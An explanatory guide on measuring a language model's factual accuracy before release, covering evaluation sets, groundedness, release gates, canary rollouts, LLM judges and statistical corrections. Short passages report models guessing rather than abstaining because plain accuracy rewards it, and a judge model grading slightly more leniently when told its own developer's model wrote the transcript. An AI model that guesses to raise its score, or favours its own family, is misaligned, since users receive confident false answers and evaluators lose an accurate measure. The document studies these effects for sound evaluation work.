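# Testing a language model's factual accuracy before release: evaluation sets, release gates and staged rollouts

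## What is tested before a model release, and in what order

Many services now answer questions with a language model, a program that generates text in response to text. The organisations that run these services replace the model from time to time as vendors release newer ones, and each replacement can change which facts the service gets right. The version now serving users is called the incumbent, and the version that may replace it is called the candidate. A candidate may also keep the same model but change the prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every question), the way the service searches for source documents, or a setting, since any of these can alter the answers. Testing before release checks whether the candidate gets facts right often enough, for every group of users and on both common and unusual questions, before everyone depends on it.

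### An invented example

A hypothetical public agency has an assistant that answers questions about benefits from the agency's official pages. The assistant receives 50,000 questions a day. All the agency's numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The agency divides its traffic into three slices, where a slice is any part of the traffic or of a test that it reports separately.

| Slice | Share of questions | Questions a day | Incumbent's error rate | Wrong answers a day |
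|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common questions in English | 90% | 45,000 | 2% | 900 |
| Rare questions in English | 8% | 4,000 | 15% | 600 |
| Questions in other languages | 2% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| All | 100% | 50,000 | 3.4% | 1,700 |

Rare questions and questions in other languages make up a tenth of the traffic and nearly half of the wrong answers.

The closest real service is probably GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that the British government added to its mobile app in May 2026. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026), it saves users from searching 80,000 pages of guidance. Its builders designed it to take new models as they appear. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that its measured accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. The remaining 10% is not comparable with the invented 3.4%, because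 the British assessors pass an answer only if it meets every standard for published guidance, and many of the failed answers address only part of the question.

The invented agency now has a candidate ready, and nobody there knows its error rates yet.

### Better on average, worse for some users

If the candidate had an error rate of 1.5% on common questions, an unchanged 15% on rare ones, and 30% on questions in other languages, it would give 1,575 wrong answers a day, 125 fewer than the incumbent. The overall error rate would fall from 3.4% to 3.15%, but people who write in other languages would get 300 wrong answers a day instead of 200. The overall rate counts every question equally, so a small improvement on 45,000 common questions can hide a large decline on 1,000 questions in other languages.

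A slice's average score can also conceal losses on individual questions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied "negative flips", questions that an older version answered correctly and its successor gets wrong. They compared six pairs of openly available models, in which the newer version scored 4 to 29 percentage points higher on average. In one pair, the older model named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth and the newer one named the howler monkey. Another question concerned a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students per class paying $15 each. The older model gave the correct answer, $7,425, and the newer one gave $2,925, which is the total for Saturday and only one weekday.

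Sheng and Lu tried to detect such flips automatically and send those questions back to the old version. They tested several signals, including the newer model's confidence in its answer, but none was best across all tasks and updates. Rerouting the riskiest tenth of requests gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe, because it also discarded correct answers from the new version.

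*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how much change an average score can hide. Cacioli put the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two pairs of models, ten times each. Llama 3.1 beat Llama 3 by 1.6 points overall but did reliably worse on roughly one question in ten. It improved in economics, law and psychology but did worse in physics. Qwen 3 beat Qwen 2.5 by 2.8 points overall but did worse in law.

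Some of this movement is a statistical artefact. A question that the old version nearly always got right has little room to improve, so any change is likely to be a decline. For Qwen, the number of questions that got worse was no higher than randomly shuffling the version labels could produce. The losses by subject are harder to explain this way, because they fell in different subjects for the two model families. Both studies used small models, far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the amount of change may differ in stronger models, but gains and losses can cancel out in any model's average score.

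### Why ordinary software tests miss it

A conventional software test supplies a fixed input and compares the output with the one correct result. For example, registering a company in the United Kingdom has cost £100 online and £124 by post since 1 February 2026, according to a Department for Business and Trade passage quoted in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Broome, 2026). A test can check that a function that looks up the online fee returns 100. An assistant, however, might reply "It costs £100" or "You pay £100 online, or £124 if you apply by post". Both replies are correct, but a test that compares them with one stored sentence will fail at least one of them. If the test instead passes any reply containing "£100", it will also pass the incorrect reply "It costs £100 by post".

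The oracle problem is software engineers' term for the difficulty of telling whether an observed output is correct. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) consider it especially acute for systems built on language models, because one question has many acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable can depend on who is asking. They also note that models generate text partly at random, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next even if nothing has changed. In Cacioli's data, comparing the two Llama versions on a single run each missed 42% of the questions whose success rate had really shifted, and a quarter of the changes it did flag were noise.

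The usual monitoring will also miss false answers after release, because they arrive as promptly as true ones and with no error message. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, describe AI systems as degrading silently where other software would crash, while operators' instruments mostly record response times and error rates. An "error" here is a failed request, so an agency's wrong answers could double without changing either measurement.

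### Factual accuracy and groundedness

Factual accuracy means that an answer's claims are true. Groundedness means that the source documents given to the model support those claims, whether or not the documents are right. An answer can have one without the other because assistants like the agency's work by retrieval. Software searches the official pages for relevant passages, and the model writes its answer from them.

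Suppose someone asks for the online company fee and the search returns an old page that lists it as £13. If the assistant answers £13, the answer is grounded but false. Somebody has to correct or remove the page, and a better model will not help. If the assistant answers £100, perhaps because that figure was in its training data, the answer is true but ungrounded. It does no harm today, but nobody can trace it to a source, and the next figure the model supplies from memory may be wrong.

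The Department for Business and Trade's *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (2026), the post Broome quotes, says that AI tools pick up outdated information from GOV.UK and also make up answers. Its example is an AI summary in Google's search results that gives the fee as £13 online and £40 by post.

Published groundedness figures need careful reading because the term has more than one meaning. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of AI tools for legal research, notes that computer scientists use it to mean adherence to the supplied documents, even if those are irrelevant or inaccurate. The study uses a stricter definition, under which an answer that faithfully cites a case from the wrong jurisdiction is "misgrounded". *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses the computer scientists' definition. It includes instructions for a judge, a model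 that labels another model's answers, to compare each claim with what the assistant received, not with objective truth. The judge must also label an assistant's admission that it could not find something as grounded. A system could therefore score well on groundedness by declining to answer (abstention).

An assistant can also score high while using poor sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scored four assistants that search the web, once for support from any source and once for support from credible sources. The two scores differed for all four assistants.

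An agency that controls its source pages faces less risk from unreliable websites, but it still has to measure both groundedness and factual accuracy. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists them separately among six criteria. An answer is grounded if it follows the GOV.UK content that the search retrieved, and factually accurate if its facts agree with GOV.UK sources. The accuracy check catches an answer drawn from the wrong page, but a false answer can pass both checks if GOV.UK itself is out of date.

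### Where gates and canaries come from

Two of the safeguards in a model release, quality gates and canary releases, come from ordinary software delivery. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes quality gates as decision checkpoints that new code passes through on its way from programmers to users. A canary release, named after the birds that miners used to detect toxic gas, sends a new version to a small group of users first. *Canary Release* (2014) notes that the practice is also called phased or incremental rollout, and refers readers to Jez Humble and Dave Farley's book *Continuous Delivery*. Facebook's first canary was visible only to its own employees, and IMVU pioneered automatic withdrawal of a release when business measures fell by a statistically significant amount. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds a control, the part of the service that keeps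 the old version for comparison. It calculates that if the canary receives 5% of the traffic, a fault that breaks 20% of requests to the canary breaks only 1% of all requests.

It is less clear how well canaries suit models. Google's worked example monitors response codes and response times, which don't detect false statements, so a canary for factual accuracy needs people or a judge to label the answers. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that the use of canaries for models working on changing data has received little formal study. In their simulations, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams when the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for a single wrong prediction. These were prediction models that retrain repeatedly as their data shift, which makes them very different from an assistant that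 changes versions a few times a year, but the result illustrates that holding back a good update delays its benefits.

### The sequence

The steps run from those that expose nobody to those that expose everyone. Until the canary, no user sees an answer from the candidate.

1. The evaluation set is a fixed collection of questions, with reference answers or grading rules, on which the agency compares the two versions. It reveals error rates on the agency's own kinds of question, slice by slice, which a vendor's published scores cannot.

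2. The groundedness threshold is a cut-off on a single answer's groundedness score. Below it, the answer counts as unsupported or the system withholds it. This step reveals answers that match the reference but have no basis in the retrieved pages, which a count of right and wrong answers leaves out.

3. The release gate is a rule, written before anyone sees the results, that turns them into release, hold or reject. It can include a pass mark, the level that a version must reach over a whole evaluation set, and a margin, the largest worsening against the incumbent that the agency will accept (statisticians speak of a non-inferiority rule). With a gate the agency can tell whether a loss in one slice is larger than it had agreed to tolerate, and scores alone do not settle that.

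4. In a replay, engineers feed stored past conversations to the candidate and examine its replies. In a shadow run, live requests go to both versions while users see only the incumbent's answers. Either can reveal failures on questions that nobody thought to put in the evaluation set. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, whose deployment simulation is a form of replay, object that most pre-release evaluations cover too little, do not represent real use and are recognisable as tests.

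5. The canary is a small share of live traffic whose users receive the candidate's answers. It reveals how people respond to those answers, with follow-up questions or complaints, whereas a stored conversation contains only responses to the incumbent.

6. The ramp is the planned series of increases from the canary to full traffic. CNCF's *Canary Deployment*, a glossary entry from a software foundation, gives 1%, 10% and 25% as typical early stages. At 1% the invented agency's candidate would receive about ten questions a day in other languages, and at the incumbent's error rate two of the answers would be wrong. At 25% it would receive 250, with 50 wrong answers. The larger shares reveal faults that are too infrequent to show in the canary.

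7. Full traffic reveals what no partial stage lasted long enough to show, such as questions that come up once a year.

A release can also return to an earlier stage. In Maiorano's system, builds that fail the gate supply new test questions, and an agency can do the same with wrong answers from a replay or a canary. At full traffic, the agency can no longer compare the new model with the incumbent, because the incumbent no longer answers users. The official pages also keep changing, so a fee that rises on 1 February can make a correct answer false overnight without any new release.

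## Deciding what counts as an error and who labels it

Before the invented agency could measure its incumbent's error rate at 3.4%, its staff had to define a wrong answer. They had to decide whether to count whole answers or the separate statements within them, how serious a mistake must be to count, and how to treat replies in which the assistant declines to answer. A person or program then had to read and label the answers. Any of these choices can change the measured error rate by several percentage points, and some can change which of two versions looks better.

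### Wrong claims or wrong answers

Most answers make several claims. An evaluator can report the share of claims that are false, or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. OpenAI reported both when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a judge with web access looked for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web as well. OpenAI's chart gives these results:

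| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main, its successor | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking, its successor | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The chart shows how much the error rate depends on whether claims or answers are counted, though newer models have since replaced all four. About one in eight of o3's claims was incorrect, while more than one in five of its answers contained a major error. o3 did very slightly better than GPT-4o by claims but slightly worse by answers. The size of an improvement also depends on the unit. From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the share of incorrect claims fell by 26%, while the share of answers with a major error fell by 44%.

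Answer length explains part of this. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with four claims has a 19% chance of containing an error and an answer with twelve has a 46% chance. A candidate that makes fewer claims per answer will therefore have fewer wrong answers, even if each claim is no more reliable. In OpenAI's chart, gpt-5-main made fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o did, so some of its gain in the answer column may come from making fewer claims.

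*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference in length when it tested four models from the spring of 2026 on 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 had similar rates of false claims, 3.1% and 3.6%. But Grok made 19 checkable claims per answer and Gemini made 11, and 43% of Grok's answers contained a false claim, compared with 25% of Gemini's. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Grok on the share of claims that were false (4.3%) but marginally better on the share of answers containing a false claim (41%).

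An agency that advises the public should probably count errors by answer rather than by claim, because a person reads the whole reply and acts on it. Its staff still need the claim figures. If the candidate model gives fewer wrong answers but also makes fewer correct claims per answer, they should check whether it has become more accurate or is only giving shorter answers.

### How serious the error is

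OpenAI's claim column gives the percentage of claims with any error, including minor ones, while its answer column gives the percentage of answers with a major error. With 7.7 correct claims per answer and 12.7% of claims incorrect, o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer, of which 1.1 were wrong. If those errors had been scattered at random among the claims, about 70% of its answers would have contained at least one. Only 22% contained a major one, so either most of the errors were minor or they were concentrated in a minority of answers.

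An agency can define severity by what happens to a reader who believes the answer. An error is major if the reader would claim the wrong amount, miss a deadline, or not apply for something they are entitled to. An outdated name for a form is minor as long as the link still leads to the right page. Raters need worked examples of each, because otherwise they will rate similar errors differently.

The agency's raters mark an answer wrong if it makes a false claim or omits a condition that would change what the reader does. For example, "It costs £100 to register a company" is true for online applications, but someone who applies by post will send £24 too little. Checking only the stated claims would miss this. The agency's error rates of 2%, 15% and 20% are the share of all questions in the slice whose answers had at least one major error of either kind.

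### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring and "I don't know" has none, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses looks better than one that abstains. The accompanying paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it surveys use this grading.

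The post illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, which the two models answered without web access.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

By accuracy, the older o4-mini wins by two points. It also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes a scoring rule that penalizes wrong answers. The evaluator picks a confidence target, t, and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so the model maximizes its expected score by following the instruction.

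At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives the penalty as 2, which does not match its own formula.) Per 100 SimpleQA questions, the scores are:

- gpt-5-thinking-mini: 22 − 3 × 26 = −56
- o4-mini: 24 − 3 × 75 = −201

The order reverses, as it would for almost any penalty. The two models tie when the penalty is about 0.04 points per wrong answer, and o4-mini leads only below that. Both scores are below zero, so a system that declined every question would have scored higher. That comparison is a little unfair, because the models' prompts didn't mention the penalty, and the paper's proposal depends on stating the target in the prompt.

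The paper calls it impractical to base the penalty on real harm, because harm varies with the application and the users. That objection is fair for a public benchmark, but an agency has one application and knows its users, so it can decide how many right answers it would give up to avoid one wrong one. If it would give up three, t is 0.75.

An abstention is also a failure if the official pages answer the question, because the user then has to telephone or search. The agency should count these abstentions separately from refusals to answer questions the pages do not cover. For each slice, it can report four figures (right, wrong, justified abstention, unjustified abstention) and leave the weighting to whoever writes the release gate.

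### Hallucination rates with different denominators

Developers often publish a "hallucination rate", but the term has no fixed meaning. For the ChatGPT prompts, the GPT-5 system card reports incorrect claims as a share of all claims, while for SimpleQA it reports wrong answers as a share of all questions. The SimpleQA results above yield three quite different rates, depending on the definition.

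| Wrong answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions the model attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions the model did not get right | 33% | 99% |

The third row is the hallucination rate from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The rate is wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers, partly correct answers and abstentions. It estimates how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the correct one, not how often users receive a false answer. The test's main score is right answers minus wrong answers, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100, which is the penalty rule with t = 0.5. When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained every time would have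 come fourth.

Scores have risen considerably since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. If the net score still subtracts wrong answers from right ones, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Since it failed to get 21% right, its hallucination rate would be 12 out of 21, or near 57%. The most accurate model can thus have a high hallucination rate, because it has few questions left on which to abstain.

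A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it knows little and rarely attempts an answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so Claude Fable 5.1's September score of 43 is not comparable with Fable 5.2's 67.

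Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports results on the public AA-Omniscience questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly lower than Mythos 5's but within the margin of error. Under a rule that adds 1 point per right answer and subtracts 3 per wrong one, each additional pair of one right and one wrong answer would have lowered its score by 2 points, and it would have done worse than Mythos 5. The models answered from memory, so the result does not carry over directly to an assistant that is given the relevant page.

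### How an answer gets its label

The method that takes the least work is to write a reference answer before the test and have a person or a judge compare each reply with it. This works if the question has one short answer, and much of the effort goes into making sure that it does. Jackson and colleagues used an automated question writer with a revision step, which changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agency's question about company registration must likewise specify a date and a method of application for £100 to be the only right answer.

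Even short answers need rules for near misses. The AA-Omniscience grader uses four labels: correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 25 is partly correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. To choose the judge, the team compared four models' labels with manual grading. They picked Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels matched the manual ones more closely than GPT-5's did, so the most capable model is not necessarily the best judge.

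Longer answers have no single reference answer, so evaluators turn to expert raters, who disagree about facts more than one might expect. Wilde and colleagues asked specialists with fact-checking experience to label claims from news answers as true or false. The specialists' agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Other experts in the same project reached 0.72 on whether an answer was politically neutral, though that sounds like the harder question. Most of the disagreement about facts was over how strictly to read a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council's structure, and raters could agree on the evidence but differ on whether it amounted to "most". The project's rule was to mark a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and a senior expert settled disputes.

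*DeepFact* (2026) tested experts on claims whose correct labels the researchers already knew. The experts had PhD-level expertise and had published in the relevant fields. They chose the reports they felt most confident about and knew that hidden test items would affect their pay. They labelled 60.8% of the test claims correctly. These were important and risky claims from long AI-written research reports, much harder to check than a benefit rate on an official page. Still, one expert's label is weak evidence on difficult material. An agency should have two people independently label at least a sample, send disagreements to a third person, and add each ruling to the guidelines.

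Raters and judges both work more easily on claims than on whole answers, so the next step is to split each answer into claims. Wilde and colleagues had a model list every statement that might be possible to check, then kept only those that made sense on their own, were specific enough to check, contained only one assertion, and preserved the original meaning. "You pay £100 online, or £124 if you apply by post" becomes two claims, one for each fee. If the postal fee is wrong, half of the claims are false. If the splitter also extracted "you can apply by post", only a third would be false, even though the answer is the same. Claim-level error rates are therefore comparable only when the same splitter has processed both model versions' answers.

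A judge with web search can then check each claim. In another test for the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used o3 as the judge on prompts from two public sets, LongFact and FActScore. One run of o3 listed the factual claims in an answer. Other runs received the claims in batches of ten, with the prompt and the whole answer, searched the web, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. Wilde and colleagues also gave their raters and their judge the date of the answer, so that they would not mark a claim as an error if it was true when the model made it.

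For the agency, the open web is a risk as well as a help, since the outdated company fees that turned up in Google's AI summary are still there for a judge to find. Its judge should search the current official pages first. (Scoring groundedness is a separate task.)

### How well judges agree with people

OpenAI had people independently check claims that its judge had extracted from the ChatGPT answers, and they agreed with the judge on 75% of them. Staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people had, which they took as a reason to trust it. That is plausible given how experts perform, but "75% agreement" is a poor summary of a judge's performance. If 10% of the claims in a sample are false, a judge that passes every claim will agree with perfect labels 90% of the time while finding no errors.

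Two separate figures are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. Their sum minus 1, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. The averages that Wilde and colleagues publish for their factuality judge give a J of about 0.5. The judge was stricter than the experts and rejected many claims that they had accepted. Senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 of those rejections and found that in 60% of them the judge was right or had caught a real ambiguity. In one case, the claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

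A judge's scores can also depend on which model it is grading. Anthropic asks its models to grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling them either that Claude wrote the transcript or that another company's model did. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by 0.1 points out of 10 when told the writer was Claude. The difference is small, and the test covered conduct rather than factual accuracy. In *NewsBench*, the factuality judge ran partly on GPT-5.5, which also had by far the best factuality score of the four models. The score may be deserved, but a judge from another company would make it more convincing. OpenAI's use of o3 as a judge is less worrying here, because o3 was also one of the models tested and came out with over five times as many errors as gpt-5-thinking.

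Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a judge's quality depends on which model's answers it grades. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, graded answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. On mathematics, each judge was about equally good with both models' answers. On biology, Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than chance, while Gemma 4 had 0.53 for Qwen's and 0.18 for Gemma's. Both judges did worse on Gemma 3's biology answers, so something about those answers made their errors hard to spot. Gemma 4 favouring its own family would not explain Mistral Large's lower score.

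### Correcting a measured rate

If the agency knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can work back from the share of answers flagged to the share that are really wrong. Epidemiologists use the same formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

estimated error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

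If the judge has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity and flags 6% of the agency's answers, the estimated error rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.77, or 3.9%.

Suppose 390 of 10,000 answers are wrong. The judge flags 80% of the wrong answers, which is 312, and 3% of the 9,610 good ones, which is 288. That makes 600 flags, or 6% of all answers. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms, even though the judge correctly passes 97% of good answers, because good answers are so much more common than wrong ones.

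For the same reason, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. It falls to 2.6% if specificity is 96% and rises to 5.1% if specificity is 98%, whereas a five-point change in sensitivity moves it by only about 0.3 points. To estimate a specificity of about 97% to within one point either way, the agency would need people to check roughly 1,100 correct answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which consists of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The confidence interval should then reflect the limited size of both the calibration set and the test set. An interval based only on the 10,000 judged answers would run from about 5.5% to 6.5% flagged and would suggest far more certainty than the agency has.

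### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Fiedler credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues, combines many judge labels with a few human ones and does not require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The agency draws a random sample of a version's answers for people to label and runs the judge on the same sample. It then runs the judge on a much larger number of answers from the same version. The estimate is:

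human error rate on the sample + λ × (judge's flagged rate on the large set − judge's flagged rate on the sample)

Suppose people label 500 answers and find 20 wrong, a rate of 4%. The judge flags 6.4% of those 500 and 6% of another 10,000. The human sample seems to have contained slightly more suspicious answers than usual, so the estimate should come down a little, by an amount that depends on the weight λ (lambda). The estimate is 3.6% with λ = 1 and stays at 4% with λ = 0. PPI++, the refined version of the method, uses the λ that makes the estimate least variable. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, that λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 3.8%.

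With a judge of that quality, 500 human labels and 10,000 judge labels give about the same precision as 800 human labels alone, which is a worthwhile but limited gain. A better judge would add more. If the judge is useless, λ falls towards zero and the agency still has a valid estimate from the 500 human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, the intervals from PPI++ contained the true value about as often as they should across the whole range of judge quality, while those from the Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared calibration set did not.

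### When the correction fails

Calibrating the judge once, on the incumbent's answers, and applying the same correction to the candidate saves work but can distort the comparison. Suppose both versions are wrong 4% of the time, but the candidate writes longer answers with more caveats, and the judge's specificity drops from 97% to 95% on those answers. The judge flags 6.1% of the incumbent's answers and 8% of the candidate's. With the incumbent's calibration, the corrected rates are 4% and 6.5%, so the agency might reject a candidate that is as accurate as the incumbent.

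Fiedler found a real case of this in the biology questions, where a correction with shared calibration indicated with high confidence that one model was worse when it was actually better. The formula divides any mismatch by J, so a weaker judge produces a larger error. In the simulations, when judge quality differed enough between the two models, the corrected comparison was worse than the raw one. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference, with its uncertainty, before anyone relies on a shared correction. This requires some of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid.

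The same problem arises with languages other than English, in which one in five of the incumbent's answers is wrong. If the judge catches only half of those errors, instead of the 80% it catches in English, and its specificity stays at 97%, it will flag 12.4% of the answers. Correcting that figure with the English calibration gives an error rate of 12% instead of the true 20%. If the candidate's true error rate were 30%, the corrected figure would be 18%, so a ten-point rise would look like six. PPI++ avoids this only if the human-labeled sample comes from the slice being measured, which requires raters who read those languages.

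The calibration answers must also resemble the answers under test. In *NewsBench*, the published averages imply that the judge rejected roughly a quarter of the claims that experts accepted in the validation sample, but across the full benchmark it rejected between 0.9% and 4.3% of each model's claims. Both rates cannot hold for ordinary claims. Wilde and colleagues had deliberately weighted the validation sample towards unsupported claims, and it was presumably harder in other ways as well. Putting the validation figures into the formula would give a negative error rate for all four models. An agency could make the same mistake by calibrating its judge on conversations that users had flagged.

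Both methods treat the human labels as the truth. If people overlook errors that the judge finds, those correct flags count as false alarms, so the judge's measured specificity and the corrected error rate are both too low. In the agency's example, if the judge's real specificity were 98% but it measured 97% against the human labels, the corrected error rate would be 3.9% instead of 5.1%. A second expert can catch such mistakes by re-examining every disagreement in the calibration set with the judge's evidence at hand. That expert should also recheck some answers on which the rater and the judge agreed, since both may have missed the same error.

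## Composing the evaluation set

Once the agency has decided what counts as a wrong answer, it needs questions to test the model on. A useful evaluation set has three parts, and the agency should keep their scores separate because they support different claims.

| Part | Source of the questions | What the results can show |
|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | Random draw from real traffic | The error rate that users will meet |
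| Hard cases | Questions that earlier versions tended to get wrong | Which of two versions copes better with difficult questions |
| Regression tests | Individual wrong answers that staff have confirmed and corrected | Whether a known error has come back |

### A representative sample

The agency draws the questions for the representative part at random from its own logs and keeps duplicates. If one user in fifty asks when the next payment is due, about one in fifty sampled questions should be about that too, even if the repetition makes grading tedious.

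A general knowledge test should avoid near-duplicate questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA contained 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because its question writers had found an easy pattern to repeat. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) removed such near-duplicates in cutting the test from 4,326 questions to 1,000.

A random sample represents only the conversations left after exclusions. For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI sampled uniformly from past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would break its content policies. It used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve models, and it excluded conversations with images. If the agency discarded every question that contains personal details, it would lose many of the long, complicated ones. It could keep those questions by replacing the details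 with invented ones.

### Sampling by stratum and weighting the result

A plain random draw of 3,000 questions would include only about 60 in languages other than English, too few to estimate the error rate for that slice reliably. The agency instead draws 1,000 questions at random from each of its three slices. Statisticians call this stratified sampling and call each slice a stratum. At the incumbent's error rates, the agency would find 20 wrong answers to common questions, 150 to rare ones and 200 in other languages. That is 370 wrong answers out of 3,000, a raw average of 12.3%.

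No user population experiences that rate, because the sample contains far more difficult questions than the traffic does. To estimate what users will meet, the agency multiplies each stratum's error rate by its share of traffic and adds the results:

overall error rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + (share₃ × rate₃)

= 0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 15% + 0.02 × 20% = 3.4%

Any statement about how often the public gets a wrong answer should use the weighted figure. The raw figure is right for planning the work of the staff who will read the 370 wrong answers. It is also right if the agency has decided to count the three groups equally regardless of size. That policy is defensible, but the agency should state it.

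The choice between a weighted and a raw average can change which model comes out better. The candidate described earlier beats the incumbent on the weighted average, but its three rates of 1.5%, 15% and 30% have a raw average of 15.5%, worse than the incumbent's 12.3%. The agency should therefore publish the separate rates beside whichever average it uses.

Weighting works for any division into strata. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* proves that the weighted estimate is unbiased however many questions the evaluator takes from each stratum, provided they are drawn at random and every stratum contributes at least one. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses strata based on a model's reported confidence. That confidence need not be reliable, because the random draw and the weights make the estimate valid. The agency can therefore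 sort questions with an imperfect language detector, as long as it uses the same detector to calculate the traffic shares.

Equal samples make the overall estimate of 3.4% less precise. Its 95% margin of error is about 0.80 points, compared with 0.65 for a simple random sample of the same size. Neyman allocation, the method in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), sets each stratum's sample in proportion to its traffic share times the standard deviation of its results. Here it would take about 2,325 common questions, 527 rare ones and 148 in other languages, and reduce the margin to 0.58 points. That design is better if only the overall rate matters, but an agency worried about its smaller groups is better off with equal samples, despite the wider margin.

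The correction can be large. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, deliberately drew 40% of its sample from add-ons that contain scripts, which make up 11.5% of the population. In the raw sample, 38.7% of add-ons had flaws. Weighting lowered that share to 27.3%, close to the 26.1% that an automated detector found in the full collection.

Published leaderboards often use equal weights too. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe a suite of four factuality tests from Google whose main score is the plain average of the four. These are two of the results from December 2025:

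| Part | What the model does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Writes a long answer using only a supplied document | 74.2% | 69.0% |
| Multimodal | Answers questions about an image | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| Parametric | Recalls facts without any tools | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| Search | Answers multi-step questions with a search engine | 63.9% | 83.8% |
| Average | | 62.1% | 68.8% |

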